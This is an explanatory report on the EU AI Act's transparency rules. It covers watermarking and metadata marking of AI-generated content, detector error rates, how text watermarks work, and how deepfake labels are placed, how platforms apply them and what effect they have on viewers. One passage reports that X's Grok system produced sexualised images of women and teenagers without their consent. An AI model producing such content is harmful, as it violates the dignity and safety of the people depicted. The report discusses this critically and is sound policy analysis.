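Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) tested 50 widely used image generators. They made at least two images with each, one from a neutral prompt and one from a deepfake prompt, then examined the files, the documentation and any available code. They found machine-readable marks in 19 systems (38%), though five of these marked only some of their images. Twelve systems used metadata, five of them C2PA, and eight used an invisible watermark. Only Google's Gemini used both, and its metadata was not C2PA.

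Marking rates varied widely by type of company. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models marked their images, but only 11 of the other 40 systems did. Most of those 40 were apps and websites built on somebody else's model.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) tested ten popular image and video tools on 21 September 2026. Of the 17 files generated, 15 had a machine-readable signal. The other two came from Luma, which used only a visible watermark. Files from six tools had verifiable C2PA credentials. Files from Gemini, OpenAI's tool and Runway's tool had both C2PA credentials and a SynthID watermark.

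The 38% and 88% figures are not directly comparable, because the later study covers well-known tools, whose makers were already the most likely to mark images in 2025. Neither study shows whether the small apps have caught up. Both may also have missed watermarks that have no public detector, so the count of tools with two layers, three out of ten, is a minimum. The 2026 test took place before the 2 December deadline for existing systems.

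The later study also shows how fragile metadata is. The researchers uploaded the files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, then downloaded them where they could. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's checkers can detect. This fits the Code's assumption that watermarks outlast metadata.

### How well watermarks work

The broadest recent comparison of watermarking methods for images, audio and video is the October 2026 benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues at the company Original Pictures Technologies. They tested 12 openly available methods on 85 images, 46 audio clips and six short videos, against ordinary alterations such as compression, resizing and cropping. PixelSeal gave the best balance of quality, robustness, speed and cost for images and video, and AudioSeal did for audio.

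When the researchers tested watermarks and fingerprints on the same altered image copies, they could identify only 69% by at least one of the two methods. The methods can also interfere with each other. Adding a watermark changed one standard fingerprint so much that 62% of images no longer matched their own earlier fingerprint, which suggests that providers should compute the fingerprint after watermarking. The study does not include SynthID for images, the watermark in OpenAI's and Google's pictures, so it doesn't show how well that watermark survives.

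More surprisingly, the built-in detector of TrustMark, another image watermark, reported a mark in 5 to 13 of the 85 unmarked images (5.9% to 15.3%), depending on the version. The sample is small, but such false-positive rates would make a public detector almost useless, because most of the content it checks may be unmarked.

Suppose a platform checks a million images, 10,000 of which have an AI watermark. Its detector finds 90% of the watermarks and wrongly flags 1% of the other images. It would flag 9,000 images correctly and 9,900 wrongly, so more than half of its flags would be false. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, there would be 990 false flags, about a tenth of all flags. At TrustMark's lowest measured false-positive rate, there would be more than 58,000 false flags.

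One remedy is to test for a known message instead of accepting anything that looks like a valid one. If unmarked images produce random bits, the probability that at least *k* of *n* bits match the expected message by chance is

$$P(k,n)=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}2^{-n}$$

For a 100-bit message, requiring at least 74 matching bits keeps the chance of a false match below one in a million. A 16-bit message is too short to meet that standard, since even a perfect match occurs by chance about once in 65,536 tries. The Code sets no maximum for this error rate, but signatories must demonstrate "low error rates", for now against internal benchmarks and industry practice.

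A text watermark is instead built into the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a language model often has several equally good next words and normally picks one at random. With a watermark, the pick depends on a secret key and the preceding words. In SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind method that Anthropic adapted, the key gives each candidate word a score, and words with higher scores are more likely to be chosen. A detector with the same key recalculates and averages the scores. A long watermarked passage should have a higher average than text written without the key, which should score close to chance.

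The method works only when Claude can choose between different words. Short answers, exact facts and computer code leave few such choices, and light proofreading changes too few words to leave a detectable pattern. A positive result also doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it.

Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. On prose, the watermark affected quality no more than changing the random seed did. On code, it lowered one model's correctness by three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other's, but detection was close to chance. These results support Bontcheva's reply to critics, reported by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts, though the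 small loss on code is a partial exception. The near-chance detection also means that a watermark does little to identify AI-written code, but this matters less in the EU because the Commission does not require providers to mark source code.

These results concern the published method. Nemecek and colleagues stress that outsiders can't compare marked and unmarked output from Claude or Gemini, or inspect the settings the companies use. Google reported that users rated watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini replies equally in a test of nearly 20 million responses, but it ran that test itself.

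Marks survive ordinary alterations more easily than deliberate removal. Research has repeatedly found that a determined person can defeat invisible watermarks. The Code requires signatories to assess resistance to such attacks but does not expect more than is technically feasible. Marks are therefore better at identifying content that people share carelessly than content whose origin someone is trying to hide.

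### Cost, open models and privacy

Massin, writing for Google, worries that the Code adds regulatory complexity while the technology is still changing. Smaller companies will probably worry more about cost, since they must run a detector as well as add marks. The Code lets them use marks and detectors from model developers or outside suppliers, reuse those suppliers' test results and keep simpler documentation. Some good tools, such as PixelSeal and AudioSeal, are free and licensed for commercial use. The detector remains a long-term cost, because a signatory may retire it only if the replacement can still read old marks. A signatory that closes down without a replacement must hand its detector to the authorities.

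Marking is harder to ensure with open-weight models. Article 50(2) applies to providers of AI systems, so a developer that releases only a model has no marking duty. Rijsbosch and colleagues found in 2025 that many services built on models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs had no detectable watermark, even though both developers supported one. The Code encourages developers to build watermarking into the model itself, so that services using it also produce marked output. This is sensible but voluntary, and developers cannot control what people do with a model on their own computers. For open-source releases, signatories need only advise users against removing metadata, not prohibit it.

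The main privacy concern is that a mark could identify the user. Under the Code, signatories that add richer metadata are to leave out privacy-sensitive information unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. Detection services must delete uploaded content immediately after checking it. Anthropic says its text watermark contains nothing about the user, organisation or conversation. Nemecek and colleagues found no such information in the published SynthID-Text method either, but note that a company could trace text by giving each customer a different key. Outsiders could not tell whether a company was doing this, so confirming Anthropic's claim would take an independent audit of how it assigns keys, and the Code does not require such an audit.

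## How must deepfakes be labelled, and do the labels reach viewers?

Machine-readable marks inform only people who check for them. Section 2 of the Transparency Code therefore covers the visible or audible labels that should appear on deepfakes and on AI-generated text about matters of public interest. In tests from 2025 and early 2026, platforms often failed to label AI-generated posts. Experiments suggest that labels make people warier of AI content, but not necessarily better at telling true claims from false ones.

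### The "AI" label

Signatories can use a free EU icon or an equivalent label of their own. Either way, the main element must be the capital letters "AI", in English unless national language law rules that out. The EU icon has three versions. The basic one has only the letters, so deployers can add their own text or an interactive layer. The other two add "generated" for content made entirely by AI, or "modified" for existing content that AI partly changed. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage signatories to say what the AI changed, such as a face.

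People must be able to recognise the label immediately, without clicking on anything. It should normally be part of the content, though an overlay that appears to sit on the content is also acceptable. The other placement rules depend on the medium:

| Content | First label | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Clear of other elements, for example in the top right corner | Does not apply |
| Video | At the beginning, in a similar position | At regular intervals where possible, and at least after interruptions such as advertising breaks |
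| Audio | A short spoken notice at the beginning, plus a visual label if there is a screen | At regular intervals where appropriate, and at least after interruptions |
| Text | Above the text, near the headline or in a colophon at the beginning | None required |

A podcast that clones a politician's voice could open with "This voice is AI-generated", repeat the notice after each advertising break and show the "AI" label in the podcast app. Repeating the notice helps people who see or hear only a clip. A signatory may use a distinctive sound instead of a spoken notice, but must explain to listeners what it means.

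The Commission warns that the official icon "does not establish legal compliance by itself" (quoted in Smashing Magazine's *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling*, 2026). An icon that is barely visible or appears for only a second is not enough.

User tests in several member states measured whether people noticed, recognised, understood and trusted the icon designs, and how authentic they thought the content was. According to Bontcheva and colleagues, people noticed all the designs, but those with a word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clearer. The Code still makes the word optional, so a signatory can comply by using the less clear version. The Code says the study will be published later. It gives no sample size and reports no results on whether the icon changed people's belief in false claims or their willingness to share them.

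*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research in which people correctly associated the label "AI Generated" with AI content but took "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. "Modified" is therefore probably a better word for the icon than "manipulated", the AI Act's term.

### Art, satire and fiction

If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work, the deployer must still disclose it, but in a way that does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work. The Code lets signatories put the label outside the picture. A streaming service could put it beside a film with a digitally de-aged actor, and a cinema could print it on the ticket. The Code also mentions end credits, but these are hard to reconcile with its requirement to inform people by their first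 exposure, so a notice at the start is safer.

The European Commission reads "evidently" strictly, so the audience must be able to tell what kind of work it is from its style, its setting and their expectations. An image that clearly mocks a politician's decisions qualifies. Realistic AI-generated Holocaust scenes on social media do not qualify, and neither does a synthetic influencer who only demonstrates a sponsored product. When a deepfake is both informative and creative, the informative character takes precedence, so the standard label applies.

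This reading could be too narrow for satire, which often informs people about politics. Satire sometimes works because the joke takes a moment to notice, and a prominent label could spoil that. But the lighter regime could be too broad for content that people repost. A discreet notice beside a satirical video disappears when someone else uploads only the video, and the Commission doesn't expect deployers to plan for sharing beyond their reasonably foreseeable audience. The strict reading seems justified for realistic footage of real people, because viewers who see it out of context could be harmed the most.

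Even a discreet label may reduce enjoyment. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites experiments in which people rated art and poetry lower after learning that a machine made it, although they could barely tell machine-made works from human ones. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) also notes that disclosing AI authorship after a first impression lowers evaluations. If knowing that a machine made a work causes the drop, better label placement can't prevent it. Article 50 still requires some disclosure, even for art.

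### Text that an editor has reviewed

The exception for reviewed text on matters of public interest lets a newspaper, for example, publish an AI-generated summary of an article without a label if the editor-in-chief has checked the summary and the publisher takes editorial responsibility for it.

According to the European Commission, human review means that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance and checks the facts. Spellchecking, automated review or a cursory approval is not enough. A website must label its AI-generated articles if another AI system edits them and a human checks only the grammar. The exception also no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the editor signs off. The contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility must be easy to find.

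The law firm Reed Smith writes in *Always read the label* that this standard is well above "a quick once-over". Media companies can rely on their existing procedures, while other signatories need a policy that identifies who is responsible and describes the staff and procedures for review. The standard may be hard to enforce because the Code does not require signatories to document the review of each text. An authority investigating a single article may therefore find little evidence of whether it was reviewed.

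Publishers have a good argument for the exception. Altay and Gilardi, whose study Höltervennhoff and colleagues summarise, found that AI labels reduced trust even in true headlines, because readers assumed AI had written the whole text. A newspaper that carefully checks its AI drafts would lose trust by labelling them, even though it is as responsible for errors in them as for errors in its reporters' work.

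The main argument against the exception is that readers may want to know how an article was made even if someone checked it. The Dutch research programme AlgoSoc warned in its submission on the draft code that people might assume unlabelled content was made by a human. It suggested a quality label describing how AI was used and which safeguards applied. This would give readers more information than the letters "AI", but someone would have to verify it.

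### How often platforms label AI content

Many people see deepfakes on platforms, but the Code only encourages signatories that run platforms to offer labelling tools at upload, as it does with preserving metadata. The European Commission lets deployers rely on a platform's tool if the label is clear and distinguishable, but the deployer remains responsible.

Some platform labels may not meet the requirements of Article 50(5). Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) reports that TikTok showed its label on the video, but YouTube put its label in the description and Meta's appeared only when viewers opened a menu. A deployer who relied only on a label that viewers must click to find would probably breach Article 50(5).

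Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, tested how often platforms label AI-generated content by posting some itself. In October 2025 it reported on 516 posts across Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 (33%). Pinterest labelled the largest share, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no other AI videos. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said that labelling was a work in progress. Google and LinkedIn did not respond.

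Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports labelling rates of 67% for LinkedIn and Pinterest, about half for YouTube and about a third for TikTok. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images (14%) and was the only platform that had not improved.

Incompatible metadata explains much of the difference. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, LinkedIn recognised the C2PA metadata from Google and OpenAI but not the older IPTC metadata that Meta uses. Pinterest recognised Meta's and OpenAI's metadata but not Google's version of C2PA. Each platform recognised output from two of the three companies, which fits their identical 67% rates. Instagram seemed to read IPTC metadata but not C2PA, even though its owner, Meta, helps run the C2PA coalition.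 Platforms could fix much of this by reading both formats, and generators could help by writing both.

The Washington Post uploaded one video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms, after confirming that it carried Content Credentials. *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight removed the credentials and that only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open. Google replied that adoption would take time. The test is a little unfair to Meta and Pinterest, whose promises to label content using the credentials covered images but not video.

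These tests use content known to be AI-generated, so they are good at finding failures in automatic labelling. They can't show how often ordinary users see labels, because the testers chose the generators and the posts. Two other studies examined content already on the platforms.

*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. It found 140 different TikTok videos with AI imagery. Of the AI content in the TikTok results, 58% had no label in the first round of data collection and 41% had none in the second. On Instagram, only 3 of 13 AI posts had a label. Creators had added all but one of the TikTok labels. TikTok's figures for the second half of 2025 suggest a much larger share of automatic labels, but they cover all videos in the EU rather than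 popular search results.

For a Science Feedback study of false or misleading posts in October 2025, professional fact-checkers examined 500 posts from each of six platforms in each of France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Widely viewed posts were more likely to be sampled. Only 16.5% of the misleading posts with AI-generated images or video had a visible label from the platform or the creator.

The real share could be even lower in both studies, because reviewers recognise unlabelled AI content mainly by eye and probably miss the most convincing fakes.

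All these tests predate 2 August 2026, when Article 50 began to apply, and there appears to have been no comparable audit since. Some platforms have changed their practices. YouTube had begun to label AI videos automatically by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (2026). Meta has automatically labelled AI-generated advertisements on Facebook and Instagram since 1 June, according to the trade site Compare the Cloud's *Seven platforms, one rule*, but the policy doesn't cover ordinary posts.

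### What labels do to viewers

Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 1,354 people in the United States and Europe simulated news posts and asked them how true the claims were. Their experiment is the most useful for judging labels on images because it included true and false claims with both AI-generated and human-made pictures.

Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI-generated images, as intended. But they also made people more hesitant to believe true claims with labelled AI images and more likely to believe false claims with real photographs. Participants became worse overall at distinguishing true from false information, according to *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (Koltermann, 2026), written for the institute of the study's lead author.

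People seem to use the label to judge whether a picture is true, although it describes only how the picture was made. A genuine photograph with a false caption needs no AI label, and may look more trustworthy beside posts that have one. Researchers had already found a similar "implied truth effect" with fact-checkers' warnings. According to the literature review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, that effect persisted even after participants learned how the warnings worked, which suggests that public information campaigns may not solve the problem.

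The study's participants knew they had to judge each claim, so they probably paid more attention to the posts than people scrolling through a feed do. The experiment can't show whether people get used to labels after seeing thousands of them.

Labels on text seem to change readers' opinions of the article more than their opinions of its subject. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of UK adults, which should represent the population better than the volunteer panels in most such research. Half saw an article with an AI label and half saw it without one. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy but had limited broader effects.

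*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested AI-generated arguments about public policies on 1,601 Americans. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages were about equally persuasive in all three groups. Calling the model an "expert" may have offset some distrust, so a plain "AI" icon could have a different effect. But the result suggests that labelling alone will not make AI-written propaganda much less persuasive.

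The evidence on whether labels reduce sharing is mixed. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), a fact-checking newsletter, reports studies in which labels made people less willing to share articles. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a study by Li and Yang that found no significant effect on sharing intentions, and another by Gamage and colleagues in which none of ten label designs affected engagement. RMIT also describes an experiment in which people continued to rely on the content of a deepfake video after learning that it was fake.

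### Makers who will not label

One objection is that people who make deepfakes to deceive others will not label them. The usual reply is that AI providers must also mark generated content and very large platforms have duties under the DSA, and neither safeguard depends on the maker's honesty.

This reply is convincing when someone makes a fake with a mainstream generator and uploads the original file, though the platform must still read the mark and show a label, which Instagram rarely did in Indicator's test. The reply is much weaker when the deceiver is skilled and can choose a tool that adds no marks or remove the marks from a file.

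Labels are also the wrong remedy for many of the worst deepfakes. *What the EU's New AI Code of Practice Means for Labeling Deepfakes* (Garina, 2026) gives the example of sexualised images of women and teenagers that X's Grok system produced without their consent. A label would not have made these images acceptable. Platforms should remove them, so the DSA and criminal law matter more for such images than the Transparency Code.

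Partial labelling may even help people who make lawful but misleading deepfakes. If honest companies label their content, viewers may take an unlabelled malicious fake for a real recording. The results of Höltervennhoff and colleagues make this plausible, though they found the effect for false claims with human-made images. Better automatic labelling would reduce the risk from deepfakes that still carry a mark, but could make unmarked ones more believable.
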